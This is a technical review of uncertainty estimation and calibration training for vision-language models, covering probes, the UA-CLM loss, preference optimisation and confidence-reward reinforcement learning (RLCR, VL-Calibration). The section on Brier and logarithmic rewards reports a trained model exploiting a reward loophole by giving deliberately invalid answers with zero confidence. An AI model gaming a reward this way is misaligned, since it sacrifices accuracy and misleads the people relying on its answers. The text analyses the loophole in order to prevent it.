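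Multi-token reliability estimation (MTRE) uses the logits of the first ten tokens of a response. The main alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the logits of the first token. The first token can be uninformative. For example, in an answer that begins "There are three circles", the count comes third, and similar logits for "three" and "four" at that position may be one sign of a mistake.

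MTRE combines the tokens using log-likelihood ratios. Each token's likelihood ratio is how likely its logits would be in a reliable response, divided by how likely they would be in an unreliable one. Suppose the ratios for three tokens are 1.1, 1.5 and 2. If each token is separate evidence, the ratios multiply to 3.3. Starting from even odds, the probability of a reliable response is then 3.3/4.3, or 0.77, compared with 0.52 from the first token alone. In practice we add the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent. Neighbouring tokens often repeat the same evidence, and simple addition would count it twice. MTRE also uses self-attention, so the network can consider the tokens together.

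The tests used four older models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows AUROCs averaged over these models and, in the first four rows, also over three prompts.

| Task | P(true) | First token | MTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request unsafe? (MM-SafetyBench) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Is the question deceptive? (MAD-Bench) | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Is the self-assessment right? (MM-SafetyBench) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
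| Is the self-assessment right? (MAD-Bench) | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Is the count of circles right? | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Is the count of triangles right? | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Is the count of line crossings right? | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Is the answer right? (MathVista) | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first two tasks classify the question, and one token is enough for that. MTRE helped more when the classifier had to judge the model's own response. The exception was MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, where MTRE helped only with self-assessments, raising the average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79.

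MTRE adds little for answers only a few tokens long, such as "50 mg". It also needs all the logits for each token, about 32,000 with LLaVA. In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025) try a lighter method, training traditional machine-learning models on signals from the next-token probabilities.

### Learning the dataset instead of the error

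A trained estimator can score well by recognizing types of question rather than detecting mistakes in individual answers. Suppose half the questions in a test are yes-or-no and the model gets 60% of them right, while the other half are open-ended and it gets 2% right. An estimator that recognized only the type of question would have an AUROC of 0.84, even though it couldn't tell right from wrong among the open-ended answers.

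This may explain part of HARMONY's result on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions that includes both types. HARMONY had an AUROC of 0.97 for LLaVA-13B, compared with 0.82 for the length-averaged token score, but LARS and MSF also reached 0.97. Reporting AUROC separately for each question type would show whether this explanation is right.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found similar shortcuts in datasets that test whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions. In one, a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 from the question text alone, because the dataset's creators had made questions unanswerable by removing options. In another, masking left traces in the images, and a probe reached 1.00 from the images alone. On a dataset built to avoid such clues, probes given only the question or only the image scored about 0.48. VizWiz also contains many unanswerable questions, but the experiment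 that removed HARMONY's inputs covered only A-OKVQA, so it did not test whether HARMONY relies on similar shortcuts on VizWiz.

The labels can also make a probe look better than it is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that rule-based correctness labels can make a probe seem to detect correctness, even when it is tested on other data. If the labels come from ROUGE-L, for example, a probe can succeed on every dataset by learning to recognize long answers. The paper also reports that, for text-only models, ten simple features of the written answer matched or beat probes on hidden states.

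### Moving a trained estimator

Mushtaq and colleagues tested transfer by training on A-OKVQA and gradually adding OK-VQA questions to the test set. AUROC fell for all the trained estimators as more were added, though HARMONY's stayed highest. It also fell for the length-averaged token score, which is untrained, so OK-VQA answers may simply be harder to rank. The two datasets are also similar, so this is a mild test of transfer.

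*VIB-Probe* (2026) trained a probe on part of POPE, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about objects, and reports that the probe transferred to other datasets and tasks. With text-only models, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained a detector on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. The detector stayed above chance for all the models, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 for Qwen.

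Moving a detector to a different model is harder. *HALMES* (2026) used attention patterns to detect hallucinations in vision-language models. AUROC was above 0.90 on the model that supplied the training data, but fell to 0.80 and 0.86 when the detectors were transferred to a different model. The transferred detectors also flagged about a third of the passages without hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of trained detector on three text-only models of similar size, and their performance dropped almost to chance on a model they weren't trained on. Hidden states have no shared layout across models, so the same position in the vector can encode unrelated things in two models.

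Someone with 200 labelled answers should therefore fit a calibration map, and add an image-based signal if ranking matters enough to justify the extra samples. A probe is worth trying with several thousand labels and access to the model's hidden states or logits. It should beat controls given only the question, only the image or only the written answer, on a dataset not used in training. After an update to the vision-language model, refitting the map takes about a hundred new labels, but refitting the probe may take thousands.

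## Fine-tuning with a token-level uncertainty loss

Unlike a calibration map or a probe, fine-tuning changes the vision-language model's own probabilities. It could make a model less certain of "60 mg" when the label reads "50 mg". But ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more certain of its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning makes wrong answers more certain

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the negative log-likelihood of each reference token, which is the next token in the training answer. The model predicts it from the photo, the question and the earlier reference tokens. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference token, not on how the remaining probability is spread across the other tokens.

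Sharpening every distribution can reduce this loss. In the earlier example, the candidates "50", "60", "The" and "80" had logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If training doubles these logits, the probability of "50" rises from 0.64 to 0.86 and the entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.46. The loss falls by 0.30 if the reference is "50" and rises by 0.70 if it is "60". If the reference is always one of these two, doubling the logits reduces the average loss when "50" is the reference more than about 70% of the time.

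A model can easily exceed that level on training answers it has already seen several times. On new photos it may be right only 60% of the time, but it still produces the sharper distributions it learned in training.

Krishnan and colleagues observed this effect. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy on wrong tokens as well as correct ones. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration during training. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The image classifier ResNet-50 had its lowest ECE after 60 of 200 passes through the data. Further training raised its confidence on previously low-confidence images almost to the level of the rest.

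### The UA-CLM loss, term by term

Uncertainty-aware causal language modeling (UA-CLM) is a loss that rewards low entropy on correct tokens and high entropy on wrong ones. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo introduced it in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2024) and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. ("Causal language modeling" is the usual name for predicting each token from the ones before it.)

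The loss draws on decision theory, which assigns a penalty to each possible outcome. Here, an outcome combines whether a token is correct with whether the model is certain about it. The loss is high when the model is uncertain about a correct token or certain about a wrong one.

At each position, let p be the probability of the model's top token and H the entropy of the whole distribution. The token counts as correct if it matches the reference token. The costs are

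wrong token: −p × log tanh(H)

correct token: −(1 − p) × log(1 − tanh(H)).

The tanh function converts entropy into a number between 0 and 1, giving 0.46 for an entropy of 0.5 and 0.96 for an entropy of 2. The loss for a wrong token is therefore highest when its entropy is low, and multiplying by p raises the loss further when the model is confident. The formula for correct tokens reverses both effects.

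| Top token's probability | Entropy | Cost if wrong | Cost if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 2.33 |

A confident error costs more than 60 times as much as a hesitant one.

### What the formula does during training

The points in this subsection come from analysing the formula, and the paper's experiments don't test them.

The loss for a wrong token can't reach zero. That would require either infinite entropy or a top token with zero probability, and the top token is always the most probable one. This has little practical effect, since the loss is already down to 0.01 in the hesitant example.

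The flattening of tanh at high entropy matters more. At an entropy of 3, tanh is already 0.995, and the push on a wrong token towards higher entropy is about 170 times weaker than at an entropy of 0.5. The loss therefore stops making the model more uncertain once it is fairly uncertain. This is probably useful, since pushing further would bring the model closer to choosing tokens at random. For correct tokens, the logarithm cancels the flattening, so the push towards lower entropy stays strong even at high entropy.

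The wrong-token term depends only on the top probability and the entropy, so it doesn't push probability towards the correct token. Suppose the reference is "50", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "60", 0.3 to "50" and 0.1 to "80". If "50" and "80" swap probabilities, the UA-CLM loss stays at 0.20, but the ordinary loss rises from 1.20 to 2.30.

UA-CLM therefore works best alongside the ordinary loss. The next table shows how the two losses combine, listing how strongly one training step would raise (+) or lower (−) each token's logit, with UA-CLM multiplied by 0.8. In this example, the model gives "60" a probability of 0.90 and five other tokens, including the reference "50", 0.02 each.

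| Token | Ordinary loss | 0.8 × UA-CLM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" (wrong) | −0.90 | −0.49 | −1.39 |
| "50" (reference) | +0.98 | +0.10 | +1.08 |
| Each of the other four | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

Nearly all of the increase in the probability of "50" comes from the ordinary loss. UA-CLM lowers the probability of "60" more strongly and spreads that probability over all the alternatives, including irrelevant ones.

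The loss counts a valid synonym as wrong. If a training answer says "sofa" and the model's top token is "couch", the loss trains the model to be less certain, but if another training answer says "couch", it trains the model to be more certain. The loss also counts a different sentence opening as wrong, such as when the reference is "50 mg" and the model would begin with "The tablets are". Some of the uncertainty the model learns will therefore be about wording.

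The loss for a token also jumps when the model's top choice changes. Suppose the reference is "50", and the model assigns a probability of 0.46 to "60", 0.44 to "50" and 0.10 to "80". The loss is 0.14. If the probabilities of "50" and "60" swap, the model is now right, but the loss rises to 0.73 because the model is uncertain about a correct token. The UA-CLM loss can therefore rise as the model improves, so the loss curve alone is a poor guide to when to stop training.

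Making several passes through a small dataset can cause another problem. Once the model has memorized most of the training answers, it gets few tokens wrong, so the wrong-token term has little effect. The correct-token term continues to sharpen the distributions, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

### The recipe for image questions

Krishnan and colleagues tested UA-CLM on one vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one image dataset, OK-VQA. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for three passes through roughly 1,000 questions, 20% of a set of about 5,000.

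The total loss was the ordinary loss plus a weighted UA-CLM term:

total = ordinary loss + w × UA-CLM, where w = 0.2 for the first fifth of the training steps and 0.8 after that.

The low initial weight makes sense because early in training, many of the model's top tokens may differ from the references only in wording. The ordinary loss can teach the model the expected answer format before UA-CLM has much influence.

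The comparison model used ordinary fine-tuning. These are the results on OK-VQA.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With UA-CLM |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, token entropy | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.537 | 0.664 |
| Accuracy | 0.589 | 0.564 |

Semantic entropy improves more than twice as much as token entropy, even though the loss acts on tokens. This may be because UA-CLM adds uncertainty about both facts and wording. Semantic entropy filters out much of the uncertainty about wording. But someone who needs a score from a single pass would get only the smaller gain in token entropy.

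### How much the image result supports

UA-CLM reduced accuracy on OK-VQA by 2.5 percentage points, or about 100 more wrong answers over 4,000 questions, although the paper presents it as improving uncertainty estimates without a loss of accuracy. The drop also reduces the maximum coverage. With a 20% limit on errors among answered questions, perfect ranking would allow the ordinary model to answer 74% of the questions and the UA-CLM model 71%. Better ranking may still make up for this in practice, and reporting the coverage each model actually achieves would show whether it does.

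The additional mistakes also complicate the AUROC comparison, because the two models get different questions wrong. If the extra errors are easy to detect, AUROC rises even if the model is no better at detecting the errors it made before. For example, if the model made 100 extra errors on 4,000 test questions, all ranked as more uncertain than every right answer, and nothing else changed, the AUROC of token entropy would rise from 0.550 to about 0.576, which is half of the reported gain. The same effect would account for only about a fifth of the gain for semantic entropy, so that result is harder to explain this way.

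A bigger weakness is that the tables don't include the untuned model on the image task. Ordinary fine-tuning may have made the entropy scores worse, and UA-CLM may have recovered only part of the drop. This is a real possibility because an AUROC of 0.550 is barely better than guessing. Hoche and colleagues' average of 0.627 for untuned token entropy on OK-VQA also supports this, though it comes from different models and a different judge.

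The tables also give no ECE for the image task, so it is unclear whether UA-CLM improved calibration there as well as ranking.

The text-only tests are broader, covering several free-form question-answering datasets and model architectures, and they also measure ECE. Krishnan and colleagues report better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning, and better detection of both wrong answers and prompts from outside the training domain. As noted earlier, the main table appears to mix two kinds of correctness label, so the size of these improvements is uncertain. The text-only tests also can't measure how UA-CLM performs when the error comes from misreading an image.

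LLaVA-1.5-7B dates from 2023, and many newer models go through more reinforcement learning before they are fine-tuned. If a newer model already puts nearly all its probability on one token, UA-CLM would start from much lower entropy than with LLaVA-1.5-7B. UA-CLM pushes hard on wrong tokens when entropy is low, so it might help such a model more, but this is untested.

### Lowering the probability of a wrong token directly

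Unlikelihood training is a simpler way to discourage mistakes. For a token marked as undesirable, it adds a cost of

−log(1 − p),

where p is the token's probability. A wrong token costs 2.30 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.3.

Unlike the UA-CLM loss, the unlikelihood loss doesn't depend on entropy. If training moves the probability from "60" to "80", the unlikelihood loss falls even though the model is now confident about a different wrong strength. The UA-CLM loss would still be high for that answer. Krishnan and colleagues include unlikelihood training in their text-only comparisons, but not in the image test.

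### Training hardest on the tokens with the highest loss

In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) tried to reduce epistemic uncertainty instead of making the model express it. They estimated this uncertainty by running a text-only model many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its predictions disagreed. This can take hundreds of passes, but they found a token's ordinary loss was a reasonable substitute. Entropy corresponded more closely to aleatoric uncertainty.

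Their method first fine-tunes a copy of the model in the ordinary way, and then trains the final model with two rules:

1. On the 25% of tokens with the highest loss, use the ordinary loss.
2. On the rest, train the model to reproduce the fine-tuned copy's whole next-token distribution.

The second rule is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. If the copy assigns a probability of 0.48 to "sofa" and 0.46 to "couch", the final model learns to treat both words as likely, whereas the ordinary loss would push it towards whichever word appears in the training answer.

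The first rule treats a confident mistake very differently from how UA-CLM does. If the model gives "60" a probability of 0.90 and the reference "50" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, so the token will probably be in the top quarter. Training then pulls the model towards "50" without rewarding uncertainty. This is better if the model can learn to read the digit, but worse if the photo is too blurred to read, because the model can then fit the training answer only by memorizing it.

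A high loss can also mean that the training answer is wrong. If an annotator misread the box, the method will focus training on that mistake.

In tests with small Gemma and Llama models, training only on high-loss tokens improved performance on tasks like those in the training data but hurt it on others. Adding self-distillation largely fixed the decline on other tasks. The method needs an extra training run, and it saves almost no computation because the model still has to process every token. Liu, Benjamin and Zador chose the 25% cutoff arbitrarily. They measured task performance but not calibration or error detection, and they didn't test images.

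### Matching the spread of human answers

Another approach is to train on all the annotators' answers instead of one reference. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, using VQAv2 and VizWiz, where annotators also said how confident they were. Their method, HaDola, starts with human labels for 5% of the data. It then labels other questions automatically, filtering out questions people would probably be unsure about and those whose labels conflict with the human ones.

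The training loss is

ordinary loss + β × KL(reference model ‖ model) + λ × [KL(humans ‖ model) − KL(humans ‖ reference model)].

The reference model is a frozen copy trained on the human labels. The second term keeps the model being trained close to this reference, and the third moves it towards the human distribution. The final KL divergence is constant because neither the human distribution nor the frozen model changes during training, so it affects the value of the loss but not what the model learns.

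HaDola builds the human distribution from average confidences, so it ignores how many people gave each answer, a weakness described earlier. If all ten annotators in the tablet example were confident, "50 mg", "50" and the lone misreading "60 mg" would each get a third of the probability. The loss would then train the model to treat "60 mg" as a serious possibility even though the label is readable.

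On the three main generative models tested, HaDola with 5% of the data labelled by people was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning with all the labels. Replacing its loss with the ordinary one lowered confidence-weighted accuracy by about 4 points on both datasets, for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. HaDola also brought the models' distributions closer to the annotators' than ordinary fine-tuning did.

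These questions about images are open-ended, though most have very short answers. Lan, Liu and colleagues don't report AUROC or ECE, and closeness to the spread of human answers isn't the same as the ability to detect errors. The experiment that replaced the loss measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the effect on calibration came from the loss and how much came from the data selection.

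Replacing the automatic labels with human ones also lowered accuracy, from 76.8% to 73.9% for Qwen on VQAv2. The model's own wording may be easier for it to learn. Training the model on its own answers could also reinforce confident mistakes, which is another reason to measure AUROC.

### Giving more weight to details the model fails to see

Preference optimization trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Its loss is

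−log σ(β × [Σ log r(better tokens) − Σ log r(worse tokens)]),

where r is a token's current probability divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the model, and β controls how strongly differences from the copy count.

Every token has equal weight, even if only one word in a paragraph is wrong. The method in Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, called UE-DPO, changes the weights using a noisy copy of the image. It finds the token that the model would write with the noisy image, then compares that token with the one in the training response, using the logits for the clear image:

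u = logit(token predicted from the noisy image) − logit(token in the response).

In the blue orange example, the better response contains "blue". The model would guess "orange" from the noisy image, and even with the clear photo it assigns a probability of 0.97 to "orange" and 0.03 to "blue". The difference between their logits, u, is about 3.5, which is high and suggests that the model is relying on its language prior when it should be using the photo.

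UE-DPO uses u in two ways:

- In the better response, it selects the 40% of tokens whose logits benefit least from the clear image. It increases their weight by up to 30%, with the largest increases where u is high.
- In the worse response, it selects the 40% whose logits benefit most from the clear image. It reduces their weight by up to 30%, again mostly where u is high, so that training doesn't punish correct visual details.

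Under the second rule, UE-DPO may reduce the penalty on some errors it should correct, because a misreading can also depend heavily on the image.

These are the hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of open-ended image tasks. The training data were either 5,700 response pairs from RLHF-V, which uses human feedback, or 16,000 from RLAIF-V, which uses AI feedback.

| Training | MMHal-Bench | AMBER descriptions |
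|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 34.7% |
| DPO, RLHF-V | 60% | 22.9% |
| UE-DPO, RLHF-V | 48% | 17.4% |
| DPO, RLAIF-V | 38% | 13.4% |
| UE-DPO, RLAIF-V | 37% | 12.5% |

The new weights helped much more with the first dataset than with the second, where the difference on MMHal-Bench amounts to about one of its 96 questions. Changing the data improved ordinary DPO more than changing the weights did. Zhang, Mao and colleagues also compared settings on these same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the gains, but every setting they list beat ordinary DPO on the first dataset.

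Fewer hallucinations don't necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates. UE-DPO cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hallucination rate in AMBER descriptions from 44.4% to 14.7%, but the model's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%. Zhang, Mao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model becoming more cautious and answering "yes" less often. They don't report AUROC or ECE, so we can't tell whether token entropy became better at identifying the remaining errors.

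UE-DPO could make calibration worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that text-only models are typically well calibrated after pretraining but become overconfident after preference training. The paper links this to preference collapse, in which the model favours some responses far too strongly. UE-DPO changes the weights of the tokens but still rewards the model for separating the preferred response from the rejected one.

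### Anchoring the model to an early checkpoint

Xie and colleagues use the well-calibrated early model directly. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the model at an early stage of training, chosen using validation data. It then trains with the ordinary loss plus a penalty of

α × KL(early model ‖ current model).

For a single position, the distribution that minimizes this total is a weighted average of the training answer and the early prediction. For example, if α is 1 and the early model assigns a probability of 0.64 to "50" and 0.24 to "60", then when the training answer is "50", the target for "50" is (1 + 0.64)/2, or 0.82. When the training answer is "60", the target is 0.62 for "60" and 0.32 for "50". The model can therefore learn the training answer without having to become certain of it.

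For its second penalty, EUA-Cal computes an average feature vector for each class and compares every example with those averages. An example close to the averages of two classes gets a more even target distribution than an example close to only one.

Xie and colleagues tested image classifiers and text-only language models answering multiple-choice questions, but not open-ended answers about images. They report better calibration than with the competing methods. The first penalty could apply to every next-token distribution with little change, but the second depends on a fixed set of classes, which open-ended answers don't have. The early model might also still read small print poorly, in which case the penalty would preserve uncertainty that further training could have removed.

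### How the objectives compare

Suppose the reference is "50" and the model confidently predicts "60". The table shows what each objective does with that token and which objectives researchers tested on open-ended image answers in the work described above.

| Objective | Effect on the mistake | Open-ended image test | Uncertainty measure in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Raises "50" | Yes | AUROC |
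| UA-CLM with ordinary loss | Raises "50" and spreads the rest | Yes | AUROC |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers "60" | No | None |
| Masked likelihood with self-distillation | Raises "50" if the loss is in the top quarter | No | None |
| Human answer distributions | Moves towards the annotators' answers | Yes | Distance from human answers |
| UE-DPO | Raises "50", with up to 30% more weight | Yes | None |
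| Early-uncertainty anchoring | Raises "50" but limits the change | No | None |

UA-CLM is the only new objective with a published AUROC on open-ended image answers. It is therefore the best-supported choice for such answers, although the evidence comes from one model and one dataset. UE-DPO has more direct evidence for reducing false statements in descriptions.

### A checklist for a training run

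Before training, set aside questions for choosing settings and a separate set for the final test. Score all the models' answers with the same judge, and compute entropy from the raw logits at temperature 1. The comparison should include these baselines:

- **The untuned model.** Without it, an apparent improvement may only repair damage from ordinary fine-tuning.
- **Ordinary fine-tuning with the same questions, number of steps and LoRA rank.** This isolates the effect of the new loss.
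- **Ordinary fine-tuning stopped early.** It takes less computation and may avoid much of the overconfidence.
- **The untuned and ordinary models with a calibration map.** If the new loss improves only ECE, the map is the cheaper option.
- **Each UA-CLM term on its own, added to the ordinary loss.** This shows whether the benefit comes from greater uncertainty on wrong tokens or greater certainty on correct ones.

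An evaluation should repeat each run with several random seeds and report accuracy, AUROC, the Brier score and coverage at a fixed error limit. It should include at least one test dataset from a different source than the training questions.

These warning signs are worth checking at every saved checkpoint:

- **Entropy falls on wrong answers to new questions.** The model is becoming overconfident, even if the training loss looks good.
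- **Entropy rises equally on right and wrong answers.** The model is less certain overall but no better at separating them.
- **Almost every training token is correct.** UA-CLM's wrong-token term has little left to act on, so further training mostly sharpens the distributions.
- **Entropy rises on opening words but not on names and numbers.** The model may have learned uncertainty about wording instead of facts.
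- **AUROC rises while accuracy falls.** Compare AUROC on the questions that both models answer correctly or both get wrong, to see whether the gain comes only from new, easily detected errors.
- **The loss becomes infinite.** In the 16-bit format bfloat16, tanh rounds to 1 at entropies above about 3.5, and the correct-token formula then takes the logarithm of zero. Replacing −log(1 − tanh(H)) with the equivalent log(1 + e^(2H)) − log 2, computed in 32-bit precision, avoids this.

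## Training a model to state its confidence

UA-CLM changes probabilities that users never see. Another option is to train the model to write its confidence beside its answer, such as "50 mg, confidence 70%". Models without this training usually write a number close to the maximum, so training needs an objective that rewards confidence matching the true chance that the answer is right.

### Why a Brier reward favours the true chance

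Reinforcement learning usually gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wild guess then costs nothing, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this encourages guessing and harms calibration. Their method for text-only models, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = a − (q − a)²,

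where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one with zero confidence earns 0.

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If p is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for a confidence of 0.7, 0.45 for 0.5 and 0.40 for 1. Because of the p² term, the model can also expect more reward for choosing the answer most likely to be right. If "50 mg" has a 70% chance of being right and "60 mg" has a 20% chance, their highest expected rewards are 0.49 and 0.04.

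Other penalties lack one or both of these properties. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between q and a, and p is 0.7, then a confidence of 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.42, while a confidence of 1 gets 0.30. The model therefore learns to output a confidence of 1.

A logarithmic penalty does favour stating the true chance of being right, but it can also favour deliberately wrong answers. If the penalty has the same weight as correctness, the expected reward is negative for any uncertain answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The model can get 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this on a toy prediction task. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its expected calibration error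 (ECE) was 0.00. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Brier score closes this loophole because its range is limited, but the weight of the penalty also matters. If we multiply the penalty by w, a model that states its true chance p of being right earns p − w × p(1 − p) on average. This is never negative when w is 1 or less, but when w is 2, it is negative for every p between 0 and 50%.

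Papernotes' summary of *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of text questions, without a significant loss of accuracy.

### VL-Calibration step by step

A wrong answer about a photo can come from misreading the photo or from reasoning badly after reading it correctly. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, published at the language-technology conference ACL, extend RLCR by training the model to state a separate confidence for each. The method works as follows:

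1. The model describes what it sees, reasons about it and answers. It then writes a visual confidence v and a reasoning confidence r, each from 0 to 10, which the system divides by 10.
2. The system combines them using the harmonic mean, c = 2vr/(v + r), which stays close to the lower of the two. For 0.3 and 0.9 it is 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.
3. Nobody has labelled the visual descriptions right or wrong, so the system estimates a visual certainty. It hides a random 80% of the image patches, runs the model again on the same description, and takes the average KL divergence D between the two sets of next-token distributions. It also takes the average token entropy H with the full image. The certainty is log D − log H, which is high when the description depends on the image and the model had little doubt about each token.
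4. The system standardizes this value against the other answers in the training batch and converts it to a target s between 0 and 1.
5. The reward is a − 2(c − a)² − 0.4(v − s)².
6. The model answers each question eight times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. This is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).
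7. In answers with a negative advantage, the system multiplies the advantage of each token in the visual description by 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 2s_t), where s_t is the token's own visual certainty, also scaled from 0 to 1. Poorly grounded tokens get up to 10% more punishment and well-grounded ones up to 10% less.

Suppose the model misreads the tablet box as "60 mg". Its description has a divergence of 0.10 and an entropy of 0.30, so its visual certainty is −1.10. If the batch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the target s is 0.25. Stating 0.9 for both confidences gives a reward of −1.79. Lowering only the visual confidence to 0.3 raises the reward to −0.41.

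One weakness of the formulas, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that standardizing within a batch keeps the targets centred near 0.5 whether the model describes 60% or 95% of the photos correctly. A visual confidence of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance that the description is right.

The certainty score also depends only on the ratio of the divergence D to the entropy H. A description with D = 0.60 and H = 0.30 gets the same score as one with D = 0.02 and H = 0.01, although the photo barely affects the second. A very confident guess from the language prior can therefore score as high as a description grounded in the photo.

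The Brier penalty has a weight of 2, which reopens the loophole. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model reports that chance, the average reward is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero reasoning confidence gets 0. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since accuracy rose during training, but anyone reusing these weights should watch for invalid answers to hard questions.

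### What VL-Calibration improved

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks. RLCR was the strongest of the other methods. These are the averages.

| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Best other method | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |
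| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Best other method | 0.731 | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.071 |

VL-Calibration also reached an ECE of 0.082 with Qwen3-VL-30B and 0.103 with InternVL3.5-4B, where RLCR's was 0.209. But on MathVista, the 4B model's accuracy was 0.730, below the best competitor's 0.772, and on MMMU-Pro its ECE was still 0.335.

The ablations, all with the 4B model, show which parts helped.

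| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from divergence only | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, with token reweighting | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking a model for two confidence scores does not help unless the visual score has a training target. Using entropy alone as the signal gives most of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE), and adding divergence mainly improves ranking. Xiao and colleagues also found that training was unstable with either signal alone: entropy collapsed with one and exploded with the other.

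The gain in the last row is surprising because the reweighting changes each advantage by at most 10%. The researchers repeated the evaluation with five random seeds but don't report repeated training runs, so some of the gain may be chance. The amount of masking matters more, since hiding 20% of the image instead of 80% raised ECE to 0.188, which is worse than RLCR's.

None of the thirteen benchmarks focuses on answers in the model's own words. A later study reused ten of them. Of its items, 62.6% had a multiple-choice letter as the answer, 36.6% had a number and 0.8% had yes or no. The other three benchmarks are a counting test, a subset of one of the ten, and questions held out from the training collection. Many of these answers resemble a number such as "50" rather than a description of a room.

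*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also tested the trained models on parts of MM-Vet, which has free-form answers, and GQA, which asks about everyday photos.

| Model and test | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MM-Vet | 0.317 | 0.352 | 0.695 | 0.707 |
| 4B, GQA | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.624 | 0.614 |
| 8B, MM-Vet | 0.405 | 0.344 | 0.629 | 0.627 |
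| 8B, GQA | 0.338 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.600 |

AUROC hardly changed, and the 4B model's calibration got worse. This small table is more informative than the thirteen-benchmark average for someone who needs confidence estimates for open-ended answers.

### Does the confidence follow the reasoning?

Yang and colleagues make a different criticism, that a model can be calibrated by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, even if its confidence doesn't respond to the description and reasoning it has just written. They test this in two main ways.

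The self-reading test measures the model's average confidence twice, first with normal attention and then with the model blocked from attending to its own description and reasoning while it writes the confidence. The answer remains visible both times. The score is the first average minus the second.

The paired test gives the model two versions of a worked answer that another model wrote, one of them with an error planted in the visual description, the reasoning or the final answer. The score is the model's confidence in the version without the error minus its confidence in the version with it, averaged over the three kinds of error. Both scores can range from −1 to 1.

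| Model | Self-reading, untrained | Self-reading, trained | Paired, untrained | Paired, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.079 | −0.018 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

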